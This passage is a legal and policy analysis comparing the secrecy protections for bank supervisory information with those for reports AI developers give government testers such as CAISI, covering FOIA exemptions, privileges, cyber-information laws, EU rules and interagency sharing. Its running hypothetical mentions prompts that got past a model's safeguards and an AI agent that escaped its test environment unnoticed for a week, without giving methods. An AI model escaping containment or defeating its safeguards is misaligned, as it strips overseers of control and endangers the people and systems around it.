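Courts may be getting more willing to order disclosure, but the evidence is limited. LexisNexis' *Bank Examination Privilege Compliance Checklist* (2025) says a recent federal ruling signals greater scrutiny of the privilege, but does not name the case. Judges were overriding the privilege for good cause long before that ruling.

Epstein would prefer a federal statute or, failing that, court rulings that treat bank supervision as a uniquely federal interest that displaces state law. Either would make secrecy more predictable, but a rule without a good-cause exception would also help executives who ignored an examiner's warning and then told investors that all was well.

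### Legal advice and selective waiver

A bank also has its own secrets, such as its lawyers' advice. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client withhold this advice in a lawsuit, but a client who shows it to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes the risk that a bank that gives up its protection for the OCC can't later claim it against private litigants.

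Most federal appeals courts have held that a company gives up attorney-client privilege over a document when it shows the document to a regulator. Congress made an exception for banks, known as selective waiver, in a 2006 statute, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). For example, if a bank's lawyer writes in an email that the bank's foreclosure practices probably broke the law, and an examiner reads it, the bank can still refuse to give the email to a borrower who later sues.

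Epstein stresses that the statute only preserves a privilege that already exists. If a branch manager had written the same email without any lawyer involved, showing it to an examiner would not make it privileged. Selective waiver also doesn't protect the bank from the agency that receives the document.

Whether an examiner can insist on seeing the lawyer's email is a separate dispute. Supervisors can point out that the examination statute makes no exception for legal advice. Without the email, an examiner might not discover that managers had ignored a warning. Selective waiver also means that handing over the email would do the bank much less harm than it once could have.

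Banks can reply that Congress would not abolish a privilege as old as attorney-client privilege without saying so. The 2006 statute covers what happens after a bank shares a document but doesn't require the bank to share it. The agency may also become the bank's opponent, since it can fine the bank. If managers expect an examiner to read their lawyer's advice, they may avoid asking for it in writing, or at all.

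CBW Bank, a small bank in Kansas, raised this fear in an FDIC enforcement case that began in November 2024. It complained that the FDIC had improperly collected large quantities of privileged material before bringing charges and now wanted to use it against the bank. CBW asked for penalties as severe as dismissal of the case, but the FDIC's *Order No. 19* (2025) denied the request. Because CBW sought a penalty after the FDIC already had the material, the ruling offers only limited guidance to a bank that wants to refuse a request at the outset.

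The supervisors' argument seems strongest for advice about a practice they are already reviewing. It is much weaker for advice on how to respond to the supervisors, because a bank needs to be able to prepare its defense. Few banks will want to litigate the question against an agency that examines them every year.

### Penalties for officials

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees, including bank supervisors, to disclose companies' trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

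The Trade Secrets Act also limits what an agency can choose to release. FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information but does not itself forbid them to publish it. In a case reported in the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. An agency therefore generally can't choose to release information that Exemption 4 covers, because doing so would be a crime unless some other law authorized it.

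A company can sue to block a release, in what lawyers call a "reverse FOIA" suit. In that 1987 case, CNA Financial, a government contractor, brought such a suit to stop the Labor Department from releasing the company's reports on equal employment, and lost.

An examiner's opinion of a bank's managers might not count as business information under the Act, but other criminal laws may apply. One forbids examiners to reveal a bank's borrowers or their collateral without permission. The OCC's rules also warn that unauthorized disclosure may bring penalties under the statute on theft of government property, as Epstein and colleagues note. That statute treats the records as the agency's property, so it could apply to an outsider who takes a record as well as to an official who leaks one.

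### Professional secrecy in Europe

European law starts with a duty of professional secrecy for supervisors and their staff. They may not disclose confidential information about firms except in cases the law lists or in a summary that identifies no firm. The duty continues after they leave the job. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained the duty's limits in *Baumeister* (2018).

Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix, a German investment firm that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. He asked Germany's financial supervisor for its audit reports, internal documents and correspondence about the firm, but the supervisor refused. German courts disagreed about how much secrecy EU law required, so one of them asked the Court of Justice whether everything in a supervisor's file was confidential.

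The court held that information is confidential only if it isn't public and its disclosure would probably harm the firm that provided it, a third party or the system of supervision. A supervisor has to apply this test as of the time someone requests the information, because a document that was sensitive when the firm provided it may have become harmless.

Business secrets generally lose their protection after five years, unless the firm shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. This presumption doesn't apply to material that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods for choosing which firms to inspect. Exemption 8 in American law has no similar time limit, and the judge in the HSBC case withheld an 11-year-old report in full.

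The ruling did not give Baumeister a right to the documents under EU law. EU countries may protect a supervisor's entire file or give access to the parts that are not confidential. The case concerned an investment firm rather than a bank, but EU banking law imposes a similar duty of secrecy.

The European Court of Justice (2018) later added that a supervisor may have to disclose even confidential information to protect someone's right to a defense, or for use in a civil lawsuit. National authorities and courts must weigh the competing interests. European banks therefore face some of the same uncertainty as American banks when a judge decides whether to order disclosure.

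### Statutes, regulations and judges

| Protection | Whom it stops | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| CSI rules | The bank and anyone else holding the record | Agency regulations |
| FOIA Exemption 8 | Members of the public | Statute |
| Bank examination privilege | People suing a bank | Federal judges' decisions |
| Selective waiver | Outsiders seeking the bank's legal advice | Statute |
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal officials | Statute |
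| European professional secrecy | Supervisors and their staff | EU and national legislation |

Two proposals that would have written the bank examination privilege into law have failed in Congress. In 1972 the Supreme Court sent Congress draft rules of evidence that would have kept FOIA-exempt records out of lawsuits too. Congress instead left the courts to decide which privileges to recognize. In the late 1990s it considered a bill that would have made confidential supervisory information (CSI) the property of the federal agencies and privileged in lawsuits. Federal and state supervisors supported the bill, but it died in committee.

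Because Congress required secrecy for suspicious activity reports by statute, federal courts keep them out of cases, including those under state law, without weighing the plaintiff's need. A bank can therefore be much more confident that a report about a customer will stay secret than that an examiner's opinion of the bank will.

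## What the law protects when an AI company shares information

Before giving a government office sensitive information, a company would want to know whether the public could obtain it on request, whether a plaintiff could subpoena it, whether sharing legal advice would forfeit the privilege over it, and whether officials could use the material to punish the company. Banks get most of their answers from laws written for bank supervision. AI companies have to rely on general statutes, and the answers depend on the subject of each passage and which office receives it.

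Suppose a developer sends CAISI a report on an unreleased model. The report describes two unpatched flaws that the model found in a web browser. It gives the model's score on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons and includes prompts that got past the model's safeguards. It also discloses that staff took a week to notice that an agent had escaped from its test environment, and it quotes the company's lawyer on whether the escape broke any law.

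### Classified information

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it must release the report to anyone who asks unless a FOIA exemption applies. If the requester sues, a judge reviews the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and requires the agency to justify its decision, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in one such case. The model itself may fall outside FOIA, which covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If CAISI tests the model over a connection to the developer's servers, it may never possess the model, but it will possess any transcripts it saves.

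Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified information. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows officials to classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it concerns certain subjects and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Those subjects include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so the browser flaws and the biological score could qualify. The week's delay probably could not, because the order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

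Classification is the strongest protection against a records request because judges usually accept an official's sworn prediction that disclosure would harm national security. But it is awkward to use, because the browser's maintainers need to know about the flaws and may not have security clearances.

### Statutes that forbid release

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects from disclosure. An agency that relies on it only has to show that the statute covers the record, and doesn't have to predict harm from release. FOIA Advisor summarizes a 2026 ruling on export-control records in which the court repeated its view that an agency using Exemption 3 doesn't have to separate out and release the harmless parts.

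The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists dozens of statutes that courts have accepted, including the one that protects banks' reports under the Bank Secrecy Act. None of them is about AI, but three could cover some of what developers share:

- The National Security Agency Act protects information about the NSA's functions, which could include much of what the agency does when it tests a model.
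- The Export Control Reform Act protects information about license applications. It would help a developer that applied for permission to give foreign customers a restricted model.
- The Federal Technology Transfer Act protects confidential commercial information that an agency obtains under a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner.

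The last of these could protect much of the report to CAISI if CAISI's agreement with the developer took that legal form. But in 2024 NIST called its first two testing agreements memoranda of understanding, and a court might not treat those as the same legal form.

### Confidential business information

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act is the main protection for most of what a developer shares. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from outside. Courts worked out what "confidential" means partly in a dispute over nuclear safety reports, where the circumstances closely resembled those of AI companies today.

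After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities set up an institute to learn from mishaps. It collected candid accounts from plant staff and gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the condition that the NRC not publish them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a watchdog group, requested the reports in 1984. At the time, courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information or would cause the provider substantial competitive harm.

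In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit adopted an easier test for withholding information that a company provides voluntarily. The government may withhold it if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The watchdog group that had sued objected that agencies and companies could now keep safety information secret by agreeing to call it voluntary, even when the agency had the power to demand it. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a D.C. Circuit judge, dissented, partly because the test did not let judges independently check whether a company's customary secrecy was reasonable.

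The Supreme Court made the test easier for everyone to meet in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps. The department first tried Exemption 3 and lost, because the statute it cited covered only information submitted by stores, and the sales data came from payment processors. The department's next argument, Exemption 4, reached the Supreme Court, which dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and it is provided to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

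*Critical Mass* therefore matters less now, because companies can avoid proving competitive harm without its special rule for voluntary information. It still helps a developer that sends CAISI a report without a signed promise of confidentiality, since the 1992 test doesn't require one. A developer would be safer with the promise. An agency can't exempt information from FOIA by contract, but after *Argus Leader* its promise is evidence that the information is confidential. *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the confidentiality terms in the June order critical for developers who want to keep public disclosure requests from spreading their models further.

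A developer's publications can weaken its claim to confidentiality. OpenAI published Astra's scores on tests of hacking ability, so it would struggle to argue that it customarily keeps such scores private. It could still make that argument about the transcripts.

Exemption 4 is a poor fit for the most dangerous material. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that an agency withholding information under Exemption 4 must show foreseeable harm to the provider's commercial or financial interests. Publishing the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would probably embarrass the developer and reduce its sales, but it would mainly harm other people. No FOIA exemption covers information simply because it is dangerous. The Navy once tried to use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps of where it stored explosives. Courts had stretched that exemption to cover material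 that might help criminals, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011) and suggested that the government could classify such information or ask Congress for a new law.

It is also unclear how far Exemption 4 covers CAISI's test results, because the government produces those itself. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its comments on Boeing's plans for fixing the 737 Max because they would have revealed Boeing's confidential information. CAISI could make the same argument for withholding an analysis that describes how a developer's safeguards work, but it would have more trouble making that argument for a score alone.

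### Officials' own deliberations

Exemption 5 covers communications within the government that a litigant could not normally obtain, such as drafts, officials' advice to their superiors and lawyers' opinions. It would protect a CAISI employee's memo arguing that the developer's biological test was too easy, but not the developer's report. In a 2001 case about water rights, the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to papers that Indian tribes had sent the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests rather than advising the department as neutral consultants.

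An agency usually can't use Exemption 5 to withhold a policy it has finished and put into effect. The exception is the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents as well as drafts.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The government has relied on all four exemptions in Protect Democracy's suit over the White House's unpublished testing framework. The nonprofit had requested records on the framework from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and two other offices on August 7, 2026. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, asking the court to order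 a response by the end of that month.

Two weeks later, the parties told the court they had narrowed the request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). On October 30 the government sent an index with its grounds for withholding each of the 30 records. The breakdown below follows Bot Mutiny's account of that index. Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) gives the same totals.

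| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions | What the government says about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | Release would damage national security; the 2015 cyber information-sharing law and executive privileges also apply |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 | It includes discussion of legal authority with Justice Department lawyers |
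| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | The names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted |

The government's case for withholding is strongest for the draft order, since Exemption 5 plainly covers drafts and legal advice. But the draft is the only record the government identified about the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no record described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

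Protect Democracy can dispute whether the framework itself was properly classified. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the June order calls for classified tests but not for a classified framework. It also quotes a White House official who told Axios in August that "just because things are unclassified" doesn't mean officials will "broadcast them to everyone." Fortune (2026) reported that the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. Showing it to companies doesn't automatically end its classification, but it could weaken a claim that the text is part of private deliberations. A judge would also want to know when officials classified it. The 2009 order lets them classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's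 direction.

The use of Exemption 3 looks weakest. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the warnings companies share about cyber threats. But the framework is the government's own document, and a list of trusted partners doesn't obviously describe a threat.

Exemption 4 suits the trusted partners' names better, because customer lists are ordinary business secrets. Protect Democracy could reply that the government's decisions about whom to clear did not come from any company. It could also cite a 2023 D.C. Circuit ruling about suppliers of drugs for federal executions, which held that contractors' names are not commercial information merely because publishing them would hurt business.

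Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of November 6, and none has appeared since. Judges sometimes reject an agency's index, however. In a suit against the CIA, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2024 that 19 documents the agency was withholding in full were already public. It ordered the agency to produce them with a new index.

The outcome matters to AI companies even though the suit is about the government's rules. If the judge accepts that the 2015 Act covers a list of customers, companies could expect it to cover much of what they send. A ruling that the Act covers only descriptions of threats would leave them with less protection than officials may have led them to expect.

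### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress passed the 2015 Act to encourage companies to warn the government and each other about attacks. It protects "cyber threat indicators," meaning information necessary to describe or identify, for example, a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an incident has caused. It also protects defensive measures, such as a method of blocking an attack.

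The Act resolves most of the lawyer's questions in the company's favor if the information qualifies. Federal agencies must withhold the information from FOIA requesters, and state records laws can't force its release. Sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Nobody can sue the company for sharing it if the company followed the Act's procedures. To get this protection from lawsuits when sharing with the federal government, the company generally must use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, so emailing CAISI might not be enough.

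Only part of the imaginary report qualifies. The two browser flaws clearly do, and so does the technical account of how the agent escaped. The biological score doesn't, because it has nothing to do with computer security, and neither does the week's delay, which is information about the company's staff rather than a threat. The prompts that defeat the safeguards are doubtful, because a safeguard that stops a model from discussing pathogens doesn't protect a computer system from intruders.

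A score on a hacking test is a closer case. The definition includes any other "attribute" of a cybersecurity threat, and a developer could argue that a model able to take over company networks is such a threat. But the Act defines a threat as an action that may harm a system's security, and a score measures only what a model could do. A cautious company would send the flaws separately through the homeland security channel and assume that the Act doesn't cover the rest.

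The Act also bars federal and state officials from using the protected information to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules. Because this limit covers only lawful activities, it leaves a large gap for a developer whose agent has broken into someone else's system. The Act lets the government use shared information to prosecute certain crimes, including computer hacking. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, including those in which someone uses AI agents to access data unlawfully. An accidental escape might not be a crime, because the hacking statute generally requires intent, but a lawyer could not promise a developer that reporting one was safe.

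The Act may soon lapse again. Congress passed it for a ten-year term, and it has already expired twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The first lapse began on September 30, 2025, and lasted six weeks. A stopgap law now keeps the protections in place until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected after a lapse, but information shared during a lapse does not get the same protection. GOLD EAGLE depends on the Act, and a senior administration official said in July that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged."

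The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, covers information that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security about the security of power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The company must request protection in writing. FOIA requesters can't obtain the information, and submitting it doesn't waive privilege. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither officials nor private plaintiffs may use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent. A test showing that a model could shut down a water utility might well qualify. A general measure of a model's hacking ability would be less likely to, and a report sent only to CAISI wouldn't be covered because CAISI isn't part of Homeland Security. The law doesn't stop a plaintiff from getting the same facts from the company's own files.

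### Lawsuits, legal advice and enforcement

A plaintiff who wants the report from CAISI has to apply under the Commerce Department's rules for subpoenas, and can challenge a refusal in federal court. Demanding the report from the developer is usually simpler. The nonprofits now suing five AI companies to freeze frontier development could do this if the case reaches discovery. No rule like the one for confidential supervisory information stops the developer from handing over its copy, and trade secrets in the report don't automatically protect it from disclosure. The judge can limit who sees it, for example to the other side's lawyers.

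The lack of an examination privilege matters most for what the government writes back. Suppose CAISI replies that the developer's safeguards are weak and that its safety team avoids bad news. If a bank supervisor sent a bank similar opinions, a federal judge would start by treating them as privileged. CAISI has only the general privilege for officials' deliberations, which mainly protects discussion inside the government, and a plaintiff could argue that CAISI gave up that privilege by sending its opinions to the company. CAISI's staff might therefore give their bluntest advice over the phone, leaving the developer's engineers with no written record of it to consult later.

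Legal advice is also less protected. Most federal appeals courts reject selective waiver, so the developer would probably lose its privilege over the lawyer's paragraph by sending it to CAISI. Under a federal rule of evidence, a company that discloses privileged material to a federal agency normally loses protection only for that material. It loses protection for related documents only if the disclosure was intentional and fairness requires the court to consider them together with the disclosed material. The developer can avoid the problem by removing the paragraph, but CAISI would then know less about how seriously the company took the escape.

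Having lawyers direct an investigation doesn't guarantee protection either. After hackers stole data on about 100 million people from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers directed a security firm's investigation. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the firm's report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. A developer would likewise have engineering reasons to investigate an agent's escape, even without a lawsuit.

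Nothing in the June order stops an agency from using what it learns in an enforcement action against the company that supplied the information. A developer could ask for a promise against such use in its agreement with CAISI, but that promise would not necessarily bind the Justice Department or a state attorney general. Bank supervisors can likewise fine banks over facts the banks volunteered.

### State and European law

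The public-records exemptions for AI incident reports in California, New York and Illinois are more definite than Exemption 4 because they don't depend on whether a company customarily keeps such reports private. California's exemption also covers large developers' summaries of risks from internal use and reports from employee whistleblowers.

These exemptions don't necessarily keep a report out of court. New York's Department of Financial Services, for example, will hold both AI incident reports and bank examination records. Under state banking law, the bank records can't be subpoenaed unless the superintendent decides that justice requires publication. The RAISE Act appears to contain no comparable bar for AI reports. The protection can also change when one government shares a report with another. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but FOIA applies to the federal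 copy, and a state statute isn't grounds for withholding it under Exemption 3.

European law comes closer to treating AI developers like banks. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, investigations and national security. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. EU treaty law separately binds Commission staff to professional secrecy.

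Despite Article 78, people can still request documents under the EU's general transparency law, which protects commercial interests and investigations unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. Courts have not yet settled how the two laws apply together to AI files. Article 78 also lets authorities share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, and it does not stop the Commission from using a company's own answers to fine it.

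### Which gaps Congress might fill

A group of US senators told the administration in August that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models requires a law, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The proposal that has moved furthest, a ten-year renewal of the 2015 Act that the House included in its defense bill, would only preserve existing protection. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The present Act doesn't mention AI, and according to Protect Democracy's memorandum, commentators see its coverage of AI-assisted sharing as an open question for the renewal. Even if the renewal covered such sharing broadly, it would leave out biological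 tests and would not give CAISI an examination privilege.

Congress could copy the protections in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies running vital systems to report serious cyberattacks. The act exempts those reports from FOIA, preserves the companies' privileges and keeps the reports out of evidence and discovery, though plaintiffs can still seek the underlying facts. Extending those terms to AI test results and incident reports would fill most of the gaps described below.

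| Protection | Bank | AI company | Does AI have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption for the supervisor's files | FOIA Exemption 8 | Exemption 4 for business secrets; Exemptions 1 and 3 for some material | **No equivalent of Exemption 8** |
| Federal control over the firm's own copy | Rules on confidential supervisory information | No general rule | **No** |
| Privilege for the supervisor's opinions in lawsuits | Bank examination privilege | General privilege for discussion inside the government | **No equivalent of the examination privilege** |
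| Selective waiver for legal advice | 2006 statute, for anything privileged that a bank shows its supervisor | 2015 Act and 2002 Act, for some security information sent to the government | **No general equivalent** |
| Limits on using shared information for enforcement | None against the bank's own supervisor | 2015 Act and 2002 Act, with exceptions for crimes | AI companies have slightly more |
| Penalties for officials who leak | Trade Secrets Act and other criminal laws | Trade Secrets Act, plus laws on classified information | Yes, for business secrets and classified material |
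| State law | Varies; some states bar subpoenas | Records exemptions for incident reports in California, New York and Illinois | Partly |
| European law | Professional secrecy | Article 78 and EU staff's duty of secrecy | Largely |

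## Deciding who else may see the information

Laws that keep a record from journalists and plaintiffs usually still let the agency share it with people it chooses. An agency often has good reason to share, since the official who learns of a danger is rarely the one who can fix it. But every new reader could leak the record or use it in a way that the firm that supplied it did not expect.

Before sharing information, an official has to ask who wants it and why, how much detail they need, what they will promise in return, and what record to keep. Suppose an FBI agent investigating a loan officer for fraud asks the OCC for a bank's examination report. The OCC could check that the case exists, send only the pages about that officer's loans, get a written promise not to pass them on, and log what it sent. If those pages later appeared in a newspaper, the OCC could use the log to narrow down whom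 to question.

### What American bank supervisors may share

Bank supervisors share most freely with each other, because several of them may oversee parts of one banking group. A federal statute lets them give privileged material to other federal agencies without losing the privilege. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would apply a single "good cause" test when the agency shares with other supervisors, foreign authorities or law enforcement. Officials could weigh eight factors, including how the recipient will use the information, whether the information is available elsewhere, and whether sharing it could endanger a bank or the financial system. The current rule has different procedures for different recipients. A single test would be simpler but would give officials more discretion.

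Some records contain another agency's confidential information. The FDIC and the states often supervise a bank together, so an FDIC letter may quote a state examiner's findings. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has asked the FDIC to revise its proposal so that banks don't release state findings by mistake.

Federal privacy law restricts sharing bank customers' records with prosecutors. A bank supervisor can send them to the Justice Department if a senior enough official certifies that they may be relevant to a federal crime. Prosecutors may then use them only for criminal cases and a few kinds of civil case.

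Supervisors have much less control over what they give Congress. FOIA states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so an agency cannot use Exemption 8 to refuse a committee's request for an examination report. The agency can ask the committee to keep the report secret, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a hearing.

American bank supervisors may share information with a foreign counterpart if doing so serves a supervisory purpose and does not harm US interests. Where necessary, they must first get the foreign authority to agree to keep the information confidential as far as its own law allows.

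### Britain's list and the EU's equivalence test

In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids financial regulators to disclose confidential information about a firm without the consent of whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns. The ban also applies to anyone who gets the information from the regulator. Section 349 lets the Treasury write exceptions, known as gateways, many of which name both a recipient and a purpose. For example, a regulator can give the police information to help with a criminal investigation, or give the Bank of England information it needs for its own work. Section 350 lets the tax authority share information with financial investigators but limits how they can use it. Under section 352, unlawful disclosure is punishable by up to two years in prison.

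With a list of gateways, a firm knows in advance who might read its secrets. But if nobody thought to list a deserving recipient, that recipient has to wait for new regulations. Publication is also difficult. The Financial Conduct Authority cited section 348 when it declined to publish a full report on how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses. In 2018 a House of Commons committee demanded the report and published it under parliamentary privilege.

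EU bank supervisors may share confidential information with a supervisor outside the EU only if the recipient needs it for its supervisory work and guarantees secrecy at least equivalent to their own. If the information originated in another EU country, the authority there must expressly agree. The equivalence requirement means European supervisors look at the recipient's law as well as its promises. They could in principle reconsider whether American secrecy rules are equivalent if the United States allowed much wider sharing, as two of its agencies have now proposed.

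### The 2026 proposals for banks

The OCC's current rule lets a bank share confidential supervisory information with its own staff, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases with consultants. The bank needs the OCC's approval to share it with almost anyone else. According to Mondaq, the FDIC requires approval even for outside lawyers.

In August the OCC (2026) proposed six circumstances in which a bank could share CSI without approval, if sharing is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. The FDIC's proposal has a similar list but refers to the bank's business purposes instead of effective supervision.

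| Recipient | OCC's main conditions | FDIC's version |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates, including foreign ones | No confidentiality agreement | Much the same |
| Service providers | US-incorporated, with a contract and a business need; the bank logs the categories it shares | Includes financial technology companies; no log |
| Candidates for senior executive jobs | One candidate per job at a time, with the board's approval | Only after a job offer |
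| Potential merger partners | Good-faith negotiations; no claims against the OCC; no mention of CSI in the merger agreement | Other insured banks only; three in five years, unless the parties have signed an agreement |
| A merger partner's advisers | US-based lawyers and consultants | Lawyers and auditors, but not consultants |
| Nonprofits, including trade associations | A limited collection, to publish combined anonymous data or argue for members' interests | Not yet proposed; the FDIC asked for comments |

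The OCC says its merger limit is three potential partners, but Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) gives the limit as two. The FDIC would also let a bank share information with a shareholder who owns more than half of its voting stock, an exception the OCC is still considering.

Under the OCC's proposal, every recipient except an affiliate would sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would limit access to people with a business need, require recipients to return or destroy the material afterward, and let the OCC sue over a breach. Service providers would also have to accept OCC regulation of their work as if the bank were doing it. Simpson Thacher expects this to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. That would work against the proposal's aim of loosening the rules, since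 lawyers and auditors can already receive the information without such terms.

A bank that wanted to give CSI to the Federal Reserve would send the OCC notice and a copy, and could go ahead if the OCC did not object within 15 days of acknowledging the notice. The same 15-day period would apply to the FDIC, but the FDIC would first have to demand the information for certain duties, such as handling a failing bank. Other federal agencies would also have to demand the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. The OCC would then have 30 days to object.

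Both agencies would relax secrecy after 25 years. The OCC would release older records under FOIA unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to withhold them. The FDIC would let banks disclose the information, subject to privacy and trade-secret law, unless it told them otherwise. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left, and the criticisms will reveal little about the bank's present condition.

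The OCC would also delete its warning that unauthorized disclosure may be a crime under the statute on theft of government property. It thinks the warning deters lawful sharing and overstates the statute's reach. The OCC could still refer a case to the Justice Department, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The FDIC proposed no similar change, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) warns that banks would need to watch recipients more closely, because they would have to rely on their own contracts for much of the protection that OCC approval now provides.

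The public could comment on both proposals until October 5. Neither agency had announced a final rule by early December, so banks still need approval under the old rules.

### Does secrecy get in the way of repairs?

Many small banks hire technology companies to run services such as checks on new customers. If examiners find those checks weak, the company that has to fix them may not be allowed to read the finding, so it works from the bank's paraphrase. Lobby groups for community banks and financial technology companies complained in the American Fintech Council's *AFC and IBCA Letter on Confidential Supervisory Information Reform* (2026) that this paraphrase can be "diluted, delayed, or misinterpreted." The OCC similarly argues that a buyer that can't see the examiners' criticisms may take over a bank it lacks the skill or money to repair.

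The OCC also acknowledges the case against sharing. Bankers and examiners would be less frank with each other if they feared a leak could start a run. Examiners might feel pressure to adjust their findings to suit a pending merger, so the OCC would keep CSI out of merger agreements. A service provider might also refuse to work for a bank that would not show it the examiners' letters.

The argument that sharing helps fix problems is convincing when the recipient runs the faulty system and sees only the finding about it. It is weaker for merger partners and job candidates, who want to know the bank's overall condition, the information most likely to start a bank run. Neither agency measured how wider sharing would affect candor. The FDIC says it routinely approves sharing with affiliates and has seen no resulting risk to confidentiality, but in those cases banks had to ask first.

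### From AI testers to other officials

Many other officials would be interested in the imaginary report to CAISI, which covers the browser flaws, the biological score, the prompts that defeat safeguards, and the week's delay in noticing an escaped agent. The NSA would want the flaws to protect American networks and perhaps to spy on foreign ones. Export-control officials would want the score, purchasing officials would want to know about the safeguards, and a prosecutor might be interested in the delay.

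NIST has announced CAISI's agreements with developers but has apparently not published their terms, so outsiders can't tell which of these officials may see such a report. Some of them work at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could therefore give the bureau the report without sending it outside the department.

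A list modeled on Britain's gateways would let developers know where their information might go. CAISI could divide up the report like this:

| Recipient and purpose | What CAISI would send | What it would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| The browser's maintainers, to repair it | Both flaws and how to reproduce them | Everything else about the model |
| CISA, to warn hospitals and utilities | The affected software and how to protect it | The steps of a working attack |
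| Biosecurity officials, to plan defenses | The biological score and the test's design | The prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Export-control officials, to decide on a restriction | The biological score, its uncertainty and a summary of the safeguard failures | The flaws, the prompts and the week's delay |
| Purchasing officials, to choose a product | Whether the safeguards suit the intended use | The developer's test records |

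Under the OCC's proposal, conditions on disclosure stay with the information no matter who holds it, a principle worth copying. If CISA wanted to forward CAISI's warning to a foreign government, it would have to ask CAISI first. The OCC's waiting periods would be too long for urgent warnings, however, because an attacker could exploit a browser flaw many times in 15 days. CAISI should therefore approve the recipients of urgent warnings in advance and review afterward what it sent.

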